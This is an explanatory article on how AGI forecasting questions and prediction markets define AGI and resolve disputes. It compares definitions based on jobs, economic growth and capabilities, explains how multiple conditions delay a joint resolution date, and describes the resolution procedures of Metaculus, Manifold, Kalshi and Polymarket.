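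The October copy still had no figure for the share of remote jobs this must cover. The creator had also pointed to the grades for AI in a Google DeepMind paper, "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso", without choosing one. These correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, so the choice could move the date by years. One trader posted a more checkable list, drafted by an AI model, but it required a 90% success rate in only three fields of knowledge work, far fewer than "anyone hiring a remote worker" would cover.

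This unfinished definition affects other markets. On 2 November 2025, a moderator made it the baseline for a series of about two dozen yearly AGI markets whose creator had deleted their account. If the remote-worker question resolves No for a given year and every earlier one, the matching market also resolves No. A Yes resolution only leads to a closer examination. On Manifold, *Will we get AGI before 2028?* stood at 15% on 9 May 2026, and *Will we get AGI before 2029?* stood at 29% on 18 April. In June 2026, Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI before 2029 stood at 64%, more than twice Manifold's figure for the same deadline.

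Traders on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* disagreed about how strict the new baseline is. The creator of the remote-worker question expected the baseline to be harder to satisfy than a demanding Turing test. Another trader called it weaker than the series' original description, which requires a system to learn quickly and from experience. An AI could replace a programmer on one code repository without doing either, this trader argued. A third replied that a system able to do most remote jobs would very likely need to keep learning. The creator has yet to specify the share of jobs required, and depending on that share, both of these traders could be right.

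### Jobs, growth and revenue

Questions about the economy can avoid the term AGI, which is why Freddie deBoer, a writer sceptical of AI, prefers them. In a passage quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, he complains that undefined terms let people "move the goalposts endlessly". He offered Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, a bet that the US economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. DeBoer would win only if all 17 of his conditions held. In February 2026, the Manifold market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put his chance of winning at 61%.

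One condition is that no occupational category in the official statistics loses half its jobs. In April 2026, Manifold traders gave this a 71% chance. A loss of that size would count even if AI did not cause it. A forecaster on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* notes that jobs in photographic processing halved between 2010 and 2015, after digital cameras had made it obsolete.

Official employment figures don't show why jobs were lost. Manifold's *In what year will AI take 25% of human jobs?* can therefore resolve without AI taking any, because it requires only that U-6, a broad measure of US unemployment, reach 25% or that labour force participation fall by 25% from 62.5%. The pandemic pushed U-6 to nearly 23% in April 2020. Manifold's *When will the US unemployment rate (U3 or U6) increase* tries to exclude such cases by requiring a poll in which economists name AI as a major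 contributor, but the result then depends on somebody running the poll.

Definitions based on economic growth require a larger change. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* cites a definition of "transformative" AI as AI that makes world output grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. At 30%, the world economy would double in under three years. On Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, the probability of one such year before 2035 was 25% in May 2025. The version with a 2043 deadline was at 45% that July, so the implied median was after 2043.

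AGI might never produce growth on that scale. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave a 58% chance, in a June 2025 copy, that output would rise by 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* uses a 25% threshold, and its median on 21 July 2026 was 3.35 years after AGI. The uncertainty is much larger than that delay, with quartiles in an older copy on Metaculus running from almost two years before AGI to nearly 15 years after it.

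Employment forecasts are even more modest. On 5 December 2026, Metaculus forecasters' median for US employment in 2035 was 2.2% below the 2025 level, with quartiles of −11.3% and +4.5%. The strong AGI question's median that week was April 2030. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile if AGI will quickly eliminate most jobs, although the employment question had only 61 forecasters. In a companion question that is conditional on AI benchmarks stagnating, the median for 2035 is a 0.7% rise. The prospect of better AI therefore seems to lower the employment forecast by only about three percentage points.

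*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found a similar pattern in a survey of five groups, including economists and employees of AI companies. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual US economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with a typical medium-run forecast of 2.0%.

Company revenue is easier to observe, but someone still has to decide which revenue comes from AI. On a Manifold market about the predictions in the scenario *AI 2027*, a trader asked what would happen if the leading AI company were a division of a larger firm. The market's creator proposed using internal revenue reports and gave Google's income from Gemini subscriptions as an example. Outsiders rarely see such reports, and subscription income would leave out revenue from any advertising that Gemini helps Google sell.

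### LEAP's definition

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) defines AGI by the ability to do work, without requiring anyone to lose a job. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the panel's Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

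| | Manifold's remote-worker question | LEAP Wave 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Employers prefer the AI to all but rare stars and very cheap workers | Outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Breadth | Share of remote jobs undecided | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Cost | Hiring the AI must commonly make sense | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
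| Private systems | Can count | Do not count |
| Settlement | The creator, who may hand over the decision | More than half of LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists |

"Every" is probably the most demanding word in LEAP's definition. A system that beats top programmers, accountants and translators on 95% of their tasks still fails if it manages only 85% for judges. The date therefore depends on the occupation that is hardest to automate, much as the MMLU subject with the worst answer key could once have delayed the strong AGI question. The 90% threshold makes the definition easier to satisfy, but employers may still need people for the remaining tenth, so AGI could arrive before many jobs disappear. Because the baseline is 2025, the standard doesn't rise as professionals improve with AI's help.

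The cost cap covers inference (running the finished model) but not training. If a consultant charges $1,000 for a report, a system that needs $5,000 of computing to write it qualifies, but one that needs $10,000 does not. Few employers would pay five times as much for the same report, so LEAP is more lenient on cost than the remote-worker question.

LEAP requires commercial availability, which excludes a system that a laboratory uses only internally. A trader on Manifold's 2028 market predicted that companies would have stronger incentives to "go dark" once AI could improve itself, because competitors copy what they see. LEAP's date could then be later than the date the capability was achieved, by as long as the secrecy lasted. Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* avoids this delay by counting systems that a company uses only internally.

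A footnote in the institute's announcement describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that exceeds "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is much harder than beating the 90th percentile, so anyone relying on the footnote would misunderstand what the panel had forecast.

### Why 2050 is not an ordinary median

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

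These years are conditional on agreement before 2100, so they leave out the other 20% of the probability, whereas a Metaculus median includes the chance that the event happens very late or never. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 makes the experts' forecast comparable. This gives a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of agreement by 2050 and a 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% chance by 2065. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the conditional median and upper quartile. A straight line between those two points gives 2057 or 2058.

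This is an approximation, because the institute published medians of separate answers rather than one combined curve, but comparing 2050 directly with a Metaculus median understates the difference by seven or eight years. If the experts had given only a 45% chance before 2100, their conditional median could still have been 2050, but their ordinary median would not have fallen before 2100.

The panel expects AI to have a major impact well before it meets this definition. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would at least match that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039 that AI meets the definition.

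The forecasts may also look too slow given recent progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of software task that a model can complete with 80% success. The experts' median forecast for the longest such task by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel's underestimate of progress in software is a reason to treat its 2050 forecast with caution, though it doesn't prove that the panel is wrong about every other occupation.

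### What a panel's agreement measures

No official statistic will record when AI meets LEAP's definition, so the institute relies on its own panellists to agree that it has. Forecasts can then be scored, but they reflect forecasters' beliefs about the panel as well as about AI.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, illustrates the problem with an earlier question on whether AI progress would be "rapid" by 2030. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time, and to report it wrongly 20% of the time when progress is slower. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above the expert's own 23%.

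The earlier question also asked what percentage of panellists would choose each answer. The institute reported those percentages as probabilities, then corrected the wording after criticism. Wave 8 forecasters give the probability of a majority, which avoids that mistake, but their answers still depend on how well they expect the panel to judge.

Ezra Karger of the institute defended this kind of question with the example of a stubborn panellist who will always call progress rapid. Karger argued that asking this panellist what his peers will say produces a more useful answer than asking for his own view. titotal replied that a single number can't separate a forecaster's own view from their prediction of the panel's answer. A forecaster might answer 50% because the technology is uncertain, or because the panel seems likely to vote at random. titotal proposed asking for both the forecaster's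 own probability and a forecast of the panel's answer, which would work equally well for AGI.

The panel could agree too late or too early. Panellists who want proof for every occupation might withhold agreement for years after a system qualified. Others might vote on a general impression and overlook a few failures, since nobody can test hundreds of occupations. Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI* relies even more on opinion, because it uses a yearly poll and has no fixed definition. It forecasts when people will start to call existing systems AGI, whatever they mean by the term.

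### Capability without adoption

One trader in the dispute over Manifold's yearly markets thought the share of valuable remote work done by AI was a better standard than a drop-in worker, but worried that it would turn the question into one of "logistics and implementation". Another suggested asking what share AI *could* do, but conceded that this would be harder to judge. The main trade-off in work-based questions is that employment figures are published regularly but depend on adoption, while answering a capability question requires testing the system on realistic work.

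Such tests are still at an early stage. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* describes vending-machine simulators, AI agents that organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and official paperwork. These tests show better than an exam whether an AI could be a drop-in worker, but running a café is weak evidence that the same system could do a lawyer's job.

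Adoption delays can dominate a forecast. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one claim was that there was a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. A commenter combined this with a separate claim about how long adoption would take and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI would replace half of knowledge workers by 2030. Accounting for adoption reduced the probability by a factor of four, even though the estimate of the technology's capabilities stayed the same.

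Forecasters on Metaculus's labour hub give reasons for expecting such a delay. One thinks new companies built around AI will need several years to displace older ones, and that many jobs include many uncommon tasks that AI will take time to learn. About 15% of US workers used AI daily in May 2026, and the median forecast for 2030 is 52%.

Publishing the statistics takes more time. In Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?*, the creator advises waiting until early 2031 for the full-year figures, and then for an analysis of whether AI caused the growth. Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* (2024) concerns 2030 but is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2033.

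## How several conditions combine into one date

Work-based questions can resolve late because employers and statistical agencies take time. The weak and strong AGI questions can also resolve late, because each has four conditions and a system that meets only three leaves the question open.

### The latest condition sets the date

Let T₁ to Tₙ be the dates on which a system first meets each of *n* conditions. The system meets all of them on the latest of those dates, and someone then has to test it and report the result. The date of the answer is therefore

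T = max(T₁, …, Tₙ) + D

where D is the delay for testing and reporting. If a system meets three conditions in 2027, 2028 and 2029 and the fourth in 2034, and D is one year, then T is 2035. The three early successes make no difference.

Forecasters don't know these dates, so they use a probability curve for each condition. The simplest is the curve for an exponential waiting time, in which the chance of success is the same every year until it happens. If the median wait is 4 years, that chance is about 16%, and the probability of success within *t* years is p = 1 − 2^(−t/4). This probability reaches 50% after 4 years and 75% after 8.

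Suppose two such conditions are independent. The chance that a system has met both is p², which is only 25% after 4 years. It reaches 50% when p is 70.7%, after about 7.1 years. With four independent conditions, the chance is p⁴, which is 6% after 4 years and reaches 50% after about 10.6 years. A forecaster who gives each of the four conditions a median of 4 years should therefore give the whole question a median more than six years later.

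Project planners call this effect merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), gives the example of a building that has to pass several tests before completion. If the electrical and plumbing tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%. Adding a heating test with the same odds lowers it to 22%.

The size of the effect depends on how uncertain each date is. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* found that PERT, a standard planning method, badly overstates a manager's chances of finishing on time when parallel tasks have similar average durations and large variances. If the forecast for each of the four conditions were a normal distribution centered on year 4 with a standard deviation of six months, the joint median would be only 4.5 years. AGI forecasts are far less certain,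 so the order in which the conditions will be met is hard to predict and the effect is large.

### When the conditions move together

Independence is one extreme assumption. The other is perfect correlation, which would hold if a single breakthrough met all the conditions on the same day. The joint median is then 4 years, however many conditions there are.

A simple intermediate case assumes a 50% chance that one breakthrough meets all the conditions at once and a 50% chance that the conditions are independent. The table also shows the longest possible median time to meet all the conditions, however they are related. With four conditions, this is 12 years. By then, each condition has a 12.5% chance of still being unmet, so the chance that at least one is unmet is at most 4 × 12.5% = 50%.

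| Conditions, each with a median of 4 years | Perfectly correlated | 50% chance of a shared breakthrough | Independent | Latest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 10.6 | 12.0 |

The real conditions are partly linked. Better general-purpose models help with conversation, exams and games, and some events could delay all the conditions at once. In Longterm Wiki's copy of the strong question's page from 15 March 2026, the two factors with the most votes were a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and strict US regulation. Either would affect all four conditions. But some obstacles are specific to one condition. For example, a cheaper chip does little for a gripper that drops small screws, and someone has to recruit a panel of judges however good AI gets.

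When one condition is much harder than the others, the joint date depends almost entirely on it. Suppose four conditions are independent, three with medians of 1 year and one with a median of 8 years. The joint median is 8.1 years. Halving the medians of all three easy conditions would bring it forward by less than two months, whereas halving the median of the hard one would bring it forward to 4.7 years. News about an easy condition, such as an exam score, can therefore be accurate and still barely change the forecast.

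Forecasters can easily misjudge which condition will be met last. In May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* called the Turing test the hardest of the weak question's four conditions because it was the only one with opponents trying to make the machine fail. By late 2026, the clearest remaining obstacle was the Atari game.

Under the formula, the strong question can also have a later median than each of its parts, even when those parts share the same median. In mid-October 2025 the median for Barnett's long Turing test on Metaculus was 10 May 2029, about 3.6 years away. If the model car task had had the same median and been independent of the Turing test, the median for achieving both would have been early 2032, almost three years later.

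The strong question's median on Metaculus that month was June 2033. If the two conditions were independent, the median for the car assembly alone would have to be about late 2030 to produce that date. This calculation ignores the exams and any testing delay. The exponential curve is also a rough fit, since the question's upper quartile was June 2045, about four years later than the curve implies. Still, reading June 2033 as the crowd's date for robotic assembly could give a date more than two years too late. The more closely the two conditions are correlated, the closer the median for the car assembly has to be to 2033.

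### One system must do everything

The dates in the formula have to belong to the same system. Suppose one company's chatbot passes the two-hour Turing test in 2028 and another company's robot builds the car in 2029. Separate questions about the two tasks would both have resolved by 2029, but the strong question would not resolve until one system could do both, perhaps in 2031. Each system's date is the latest of its four task dates, and the capability date is the earliest of these across all systems. It can't be earlier than the date by which some AI or other has done each task, and it may be much later.

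Forecasters noticed this in the 2022 tournament, whose question had four similar conditions. In the team discussions that Hadshar collected, one team expected its question to be easier than Metaculus's strong question but thought the Metaculus crowd underestimated how hard it would be for one AI to generalise across several tasks. Another team cited Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model, as evidence that a unified system was already possible, because a single network played Atari games, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Gato did none of these things at the level the AGI questions require. A Manifold trader who bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 gave the "unified system" requirement and *Montezuma's Revenge* as the two reasons.

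Under both Metaculus questions, a "unified" system should be able to explain what it is doing. This condition is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above" in favour of "a single system applicable to many problems", and is not really a test of introspection. These are two different standards, one for how the parts fit together and one for how widely the whole can be used, and some plausible systems would meet only one of them.

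A language model and a separate robot controller should count as one system if the model sends small commands, such as "grip the left wheel" or "turn the screw until it stops", and the controller can carry them out on any object. The controller, which moves the arms, then resembles the "appropriate actuators" that the strong question allows. The model reads the car's instructions, looks through a camera and does the planning. It can also say which part it is holding and could use the same arms to repair a chair.

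The clause was written to exclude a system in which engineers instead trained the controller to build this particular car, and the language model only sends "start" and passes on a progress report. The difficult entries are in between, such as a controller trained on many kinds of model kit but nothing else. A useful check would be to change the task slightly, such as by leaving out a part, and see whether the language model notices and changes the plan, but the criteria don't require this. They also don't cover a model that writes and trains its own controller, which seems more like a person making a tool than a set of products tied together.

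The other test case is an existing model that developers fine-tune, or train further, on examples of the listed tasks. For the weak question, they might use SAT problems, fill-in-the-blank sentences and Atari games similar to *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result clearly meets the standard of integration, because it is one network with no separate parts and could explain an answer or describe the room its game character is in. It might not be much use for anything else, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks can make a model worse at others.

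The text contains no general ban on training for the tasks, so on a literal reading the fine-tuned model qualifies. An administrator could still reject it as not "applicable to many problems", but would need evidence from tasks outside the list. The Turing test makes it somewhat harder for such a model to qualify, because judges can ask about anything. One tournament team argued that an adversarial test would presumably expose a lack of generality. The weak question's Turing test is shorter and less clearly defined, so it is less of a safeguard.

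The Manifold market on whether the strong question is too weak stood at 76% in April 2026, but only seven people had traded on it, so the figure is very limited evidence.

### The wait for a test

Once a capable system exists, D depends on whether anyone demonstrates what it can do. Metaculus will not run the tests itself, so a laboratory, an academic or a hobbyist has to. Under its guidelines, question writers should avoid questions that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, except for especially important ones.

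One tournament team predicted this problem in 2022. It reasoned that probably nobody would set out to build a system with exactly these four abilities, so the question would not resolve until a more capable system had them as a by-product. That system's developers might not prioritize proving that it could win an old Atari game. Another team worried that researchers would choose a different game. Both concerns fit what has happened since with *Montezuma's Revenge*.

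The single-system rule adds to the delay because the same model must produce all the results. Companies replace their models every few months, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen could use it in their longer games. One model might pass the exams in January, its successor the Turing test in June and a third version the robot task in December, but none of them would have a complete set of results. Someone would then have to repeat the tests or persuade the administrators that a newer version could do everything an older one did. A statement from the developer that one model meets all four conditions would avoid the problem.

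Requirements unrelated to ability act as extra conditions in the formula. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on a proposed challenge that required developers to release their system publicly before the contest's first day. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could prevent a positive result. A company might have a system good enough for a gold medal but fail the challenge by keeping its code private.

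D would never end if nobody could carry out the tests. One of the 2022 teams noted that this could happen if AGI changed the world too radically or did too much damage.

### Backdating

Both Metaculus questions record the day of the first public description of the system "and its capabilities", so a slow ruling doesn't necessarily produce a late date. D therefore includes any time the developers keep the system secret, but not time spent arguing about it after it is published.

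Suppose somebody shows in March 2028 that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, can meet all four conditions of the weak question. If the launch counts as an adequate public description, the question resolves to September 2026. If "its capabilities" means the particular abilities on the list, the launch page was not enough because it didn't include the Atari game, and the question resolves to March 2028. The wording supports either reading, and the two dates are 18 months apart.

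The date also depends on what counts as the system. If the demonstration in 2028 used new software that gave Astra a better memory, an administrator might decide that the qualifying system was Astra plus the software, a combination that nobody had described in 2026. The administrator would have even more reason to call it a new system if the model had been fine-tuned in 2028.

Because of backdating, it can be sensible to leave some probability on past dates, since a model that is already public may turn out to qualify. Backdating also affects questions that count from the recorded date. One Metaculus question is about how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and its median was 28.1 in the copy from 26 October 2026. If superintelligence arrived in January 2030, the answer would be 40 months counting from Astra's launch but 22 counting from the demonstration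 in March 2028.

### "Could pass" and "has passed"

A question writer can reduce the testing delay by asking when a system *could* pass a test. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a strong record on shorter-term questions, defined AGI as arriving when developers have a system capable of passing an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts. Manifold's "AGI When?" similarly resolves to the year in which a capable system exists. Barnett's question requires a system to pass and the result to be published, and the strong question falls between these two approaches.

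Suppose a system that can meet every condition finishes training in November 2028. Its developers describe it publicly and in detail in February 2029. It passes a two-hour test against experts in August 2030, and the organisers publish the result in January 2031.

| Question or definition | What sets the date | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety's definition | Completion of a system that could pass | November 2028 |
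| "AGI When?" on Manifold | Existence of a system that could pass | 2028 |
| Strong AGI question | First public description of the system and its capabilities | February 2029 |
| Barnett's question | Publication of a credible report of a pass | January 2031 |

The dates differ by more than two years even though everyone agrees about the technology. A forecaster who expects a long wait for a test should therefore give Barnett's question a later date than Samotsvety's, even if the two Turing tests were equally hard.

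Under a "could pass" rule, somebody has to infer whether a system would pass. A short Turing test, a strong exam score and a convincing product demonstration might persuade one resolver in 2027 but not another until 2031. If a resolver wrongly infers a pass, the question resolves before the capability exists. Requiring an actual pass prevents most errors of that kind, but the question then can't resolve until someone organises the test. Samotsvety avoided the problem because its forecasts did not need to be scored, and it told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit".

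An older system may also turn out to have qualified before the one that was reported first. Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?*, about a risk level in Anthropic's safety policy, uses the date on which the qualifying model finished training. It resolves only six months after the first disclosure, so that developers have time to report an earlier model. A disclosure in May 2025 started that six-month period. The Metaculus AGI questions have no such waiting period, so administrators who ruled promptly on the first system they learned of could record a date that was too late.

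## Who rules on unclear cases

Every AGI question needs someone to enter a result. That could be a website's administrators, the user who wrote the question, an exchange's employees or the holders of a crypto token. Their procedures differ in who can start the process, who can object and what happens if nobody can tell the right answer. Forecasters have to consider who resolves a question and how, because two resolvers could rule differently on the same AI system.

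### Four procedures

Metaculus has the least formal process. An administrator resolves a question when the evidence seems sufficient, and any forecaster can object by tagging the administrators in a comment. If nobody complained about the wording while the question was open, a complaint made after it closes needs stronger evidence. Administrators can clarify an open question, mainly soon after it opens or where they can fill a gap without substantially changing its meaning. They can also correct a result that was wrong on the information available at the time, so a recorded date for AGI could still change.

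The strong AGI question adds a committee of its author and two AI experts. Two votes make a majority, so the author needs only one expert's support but can be overruled by both. A new question would probably not have such a committee, because Metaculus tells writers not to give resolution authority to question authors. The nearest equivalent in the current rules is a "Resolution Council", a person or group named in the criteria of an especially important question. Metaculus can replace a council member who is unavailable. If it treats the older committee the same way, the committee that rules on AGI in the 2030s may include no one who worked on the question in 2020.

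On Manifold, the user who creates a market normally resolves it. A guide for Manifold moderators explains when they may step in. If the result is obvious, they can resolve the market immediately if the creator has been inactive for two weeks, or after a day's notice if the creator is active. If the meaning of the criteria is unclear, they first try to reach the creator, even if this takes a couple of months. If they can't, three moderators must agree unanimously on an interpretation. Otherwise they resolve the market "N/A", which cancels the trades and returns everyone's stake.

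Moderators can overturn a creator's ruling if everyone agrees that it contradicts the criteria, but they leave a poor ruling alone if it is at all defensible. A creator who profits heavily from an ambiguous ruling gets only a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. Someone could defend almost any ruling on AGI, so creators of AGI markets have a lot of freedom.

Kalshi's employees decide the outcome of its contracts. According to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, traders can submit a "Request to Settle", but staff treat it only as a suggestion. Staff apply the contract's rules to information from its named source, a process that takes from one hour to more than twelve, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. An ambiguous or disputed case can go to the board's Outcome Review Committee, which can make a binding decision. If Kalshi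 decides that the outcome can't be determined, it can settle the contract at the last traded price.

Kalshi can also change how it judges a contract after registering it with its US regulator, as it did for certain election contracts in October 2025 (*CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts*, 2025). It could presumably do the same for an AGI contract if, for example, the named company merged with another and stopped making its own announcements.

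Polymarket leaves disputes to outsiders. Polymarket says anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody challenges the proposal within two hours, it stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. Anyone can challenge it by posting an equal bond, which starts a second round of proposals. A second challenge sends the question to holders of the UMA token, who debate it for one or two days and then vote over about two more. The total time for a disputed case is four to six days. In *Market Resolution*, 0xkowloon lists the four possible answers as yes, no, unknown and too early.

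| | Metaculus | Manifold | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes an outcome | Administrators | The creator, or moderators if the creator is absent | Staff; traders can send a request | Anyone who posts a bond |
| How to object | Tag the administrators in a comment | Comment, or persuade the moderators | Disputed cases can go to a committee of the board | Post an equal bond within two hours |
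| Who decides | Administrators, or a named committee | The creator, or three unanimous moderators | Staff, or the board's committee | UMA token holders, after two challenges |
| Effect of a void result | Nobody receives a score | Trades cancelled and stakes returned | Settlement at the last traded price | Usually 50 cents a share, Yes or No |

### How a token vote could go wrong

Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" on 3 September 2026 is the kind of statement that could start a Polymarket dispute. Anyone who thought it met the terms of the OpenAI contract could have posted $750 and proposed Yes. Someone holding 10,000 No shares, worth $10,000 if No won, would have had good reason to object. Even with a one-in-five chance of winning the vote, they would have gained $2,000 on average from the shares and lost $1,200 on average from the bonds for two challenges.

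UMA rewards voters who side with the eventual winner and penalises the others. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* points out that this encourages voters to follow the largest bloc. A voter who thought that Brockman had declared AGI but expected most votes to be No would do better to vote No.

Each vote counts in proportion to the voter's tokens, so very few people may control the largest bloc. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* cites a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, which found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. The newspaper also linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, writes that the people ruling on disputed bets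 are often those who placed them. "Often" may be too strong, because a voter with an account may not have bet on the disputed question. In about one in five disputes, the investigation found a voter with a financial stake, although the voters' anonymity could hide others.

A single word in the rules can cause a dispute. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that a Polymarket contract on peace between the US and Iran stalled in June 2026 because it required a "permanent" end to hostilities, while the two countries had announced an interim agreement. The word "achieved" could cause a similar dispute in an AGI contract.

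Polymarket can publish a clarification while a contract is trading, as long as the clarification doesn't change the question's fundamental intent. Traders may dispute whether it stays within this limit. In the Strategy case, about a company's sale of bitcoin in May, Polymarket issued a clarification on 1 June and one trader lost $500,000. Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a lawsuit in July alleged the whole process is open to manipulation.

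UMA has also built tighter controls into its software. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a version that lets UMA set bond sizes and the length of the challenge period, and restrict who may propose outcomes. These limits could keep out frivolous proposals, but they would also give UMA more influence over cases that are supposed to be open to anyone.

### What a void result pays

Suppose a trader buys 100 Yes shares at 12 cents, and the price is 30 cents when the platform closes the question without ruling Yes or No. Kalshi's last-price rule would pay $30. An "unknown" answer on Polymarket would pay 50 cents a share, or $50. An N/A resolution on Manifold would return the equivalent of the original $12 in play money and take back the profit of anyone who had bought at 12 cents and already sold at 30. One Manifold trader gave this as a reason to avoid N/A in long-term markets, where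 people could lose their profits years after making them.

The possibility of a void result can also distort a price. Suppose a question has a 2% chance of Yes and an 8% chance of being void. Polymarket pays 50 cents a share if the question is void, so a Yes share is worth 0.02 × $1 + 0.08 × $0.50, or 6 cents. Manifold returns traders' stakes instead, so the fair price depends only on the other 92% of cases and is 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.2%. A reader who took both prices as the probability of AGI would conclude that Polymarket's traders thought it almost three times as likely. The distortion should be small for contracts on a company's announcement, because the lack of an announcement counts as No, which makes an "unknown" result unlikely.

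Manifold creators can also resolve a market to a percentage. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends this for events that partly happened. At 75% Yes, a Yes share pays three-quarters of its full value. The creator of the market on whether the strong AGI question is too weak may do something similar. According to the market's description, if the creator can't decide whether the qualifying system is AGI, they will probably use the average answer from a few AI safety researchers. Averaging is fairer than forcing a Yes or No on a borderline system, but traders then have to predict the researchers' opinions.

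### Disputed and ownerless questions

The Loebner Prize, the chatbot contest behind the weak AGI question's Turing test, had already ended when Metaculus opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021). Only five people made forecasts, and their median date was July 2031. They gave a 10% chance to dates before 20 October 2021, less than four weeks after the question opened. Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous on 14 March 2025.

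"Annulled" would have been a better label than "Ambiguous". The facts were clear, but the question's assumption had failed because the contest no longer existed. Metaculus introduced annulment for such cases in April 2023. The choice of label didn't affect the scores, but "Ambiguous" wrongly suggests that nobody knew whether a program had won the medal.

The weak AGI question remained valid after the contest ended because it doesn't require the medal itself. Metaculus also has a general policy that when a source disappears, administrators try to find a functional equivalent unless the question forbids it.

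A third question, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had far more forecasters (791) and a community prediction of 60% in a copy from 24 December 2024. It was closed and waiting for a result, but that doesn't mean anyone was disputing it. Metaculus can stop taking forecasts long before a deadline, and this question's deadline was still a year away. The title alone doesn't determine the answer. If "silver" means the Loebner medal, the answer should be No, but if it means a test of equal difficulty, administrators would have to decide whether Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment was close enough.

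Some forecasters have argued that a question's conditions were met before the platform resolved it. One Metaculus question asks when an AI could build a programming system that can itself write a speech-transcription program "from scratch". Commenters pointed out that existing coding models could write the necessary training script and that suitable speech data was freely available. The opposing view is that "from scratch" requires a new design. The question's background section supports this view by discussing self-improving AI, but Metaculus doesn't treat the background as binding. The literal test may therefore have been easy to meet while the event the question's author cared about was still far away.

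The longest argument was about Manifold's yearly AGI markets, whose creator was gone. Their description required AI that could "learn quickly, and learn from experience" but gave no test for this. In spring 2025, a moderator suggested using the strong AGI question, Barnett's question or Manifold's "AGI When?" as a substitute. Traders objected that none of these tested learning from experience. One had bet on the markets because they did not depend on a Turing test.

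During the dispute, one purchase of No shares in the 2026 market cut the price from 10% to 5%. A trader warned that others were already exploiting price differences between these markets and their possible replacements, and asked for moderators without positions to take part. The trader also wanted people in all the related markets to have a say, because a decision about 2026 would also bind those who had bet on 2031.

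The moderator leading the discussion later disclosed on Manifold that they were betting heavily against AGI in the next few years. They joked about choosing a Turing test, which they considered the easier standard, to avoid accusations of bias. The moderators eventually adopted the remote-worker question, which this moderator had created. Many traders had wanted a stricter standard, so the choice was reasonable. The disclosure let everyone judge the conflict of interest but didn't remove it. The moderators' guide covers creators who profit from their own rulings but has no rule for moderators who profit from theirs.

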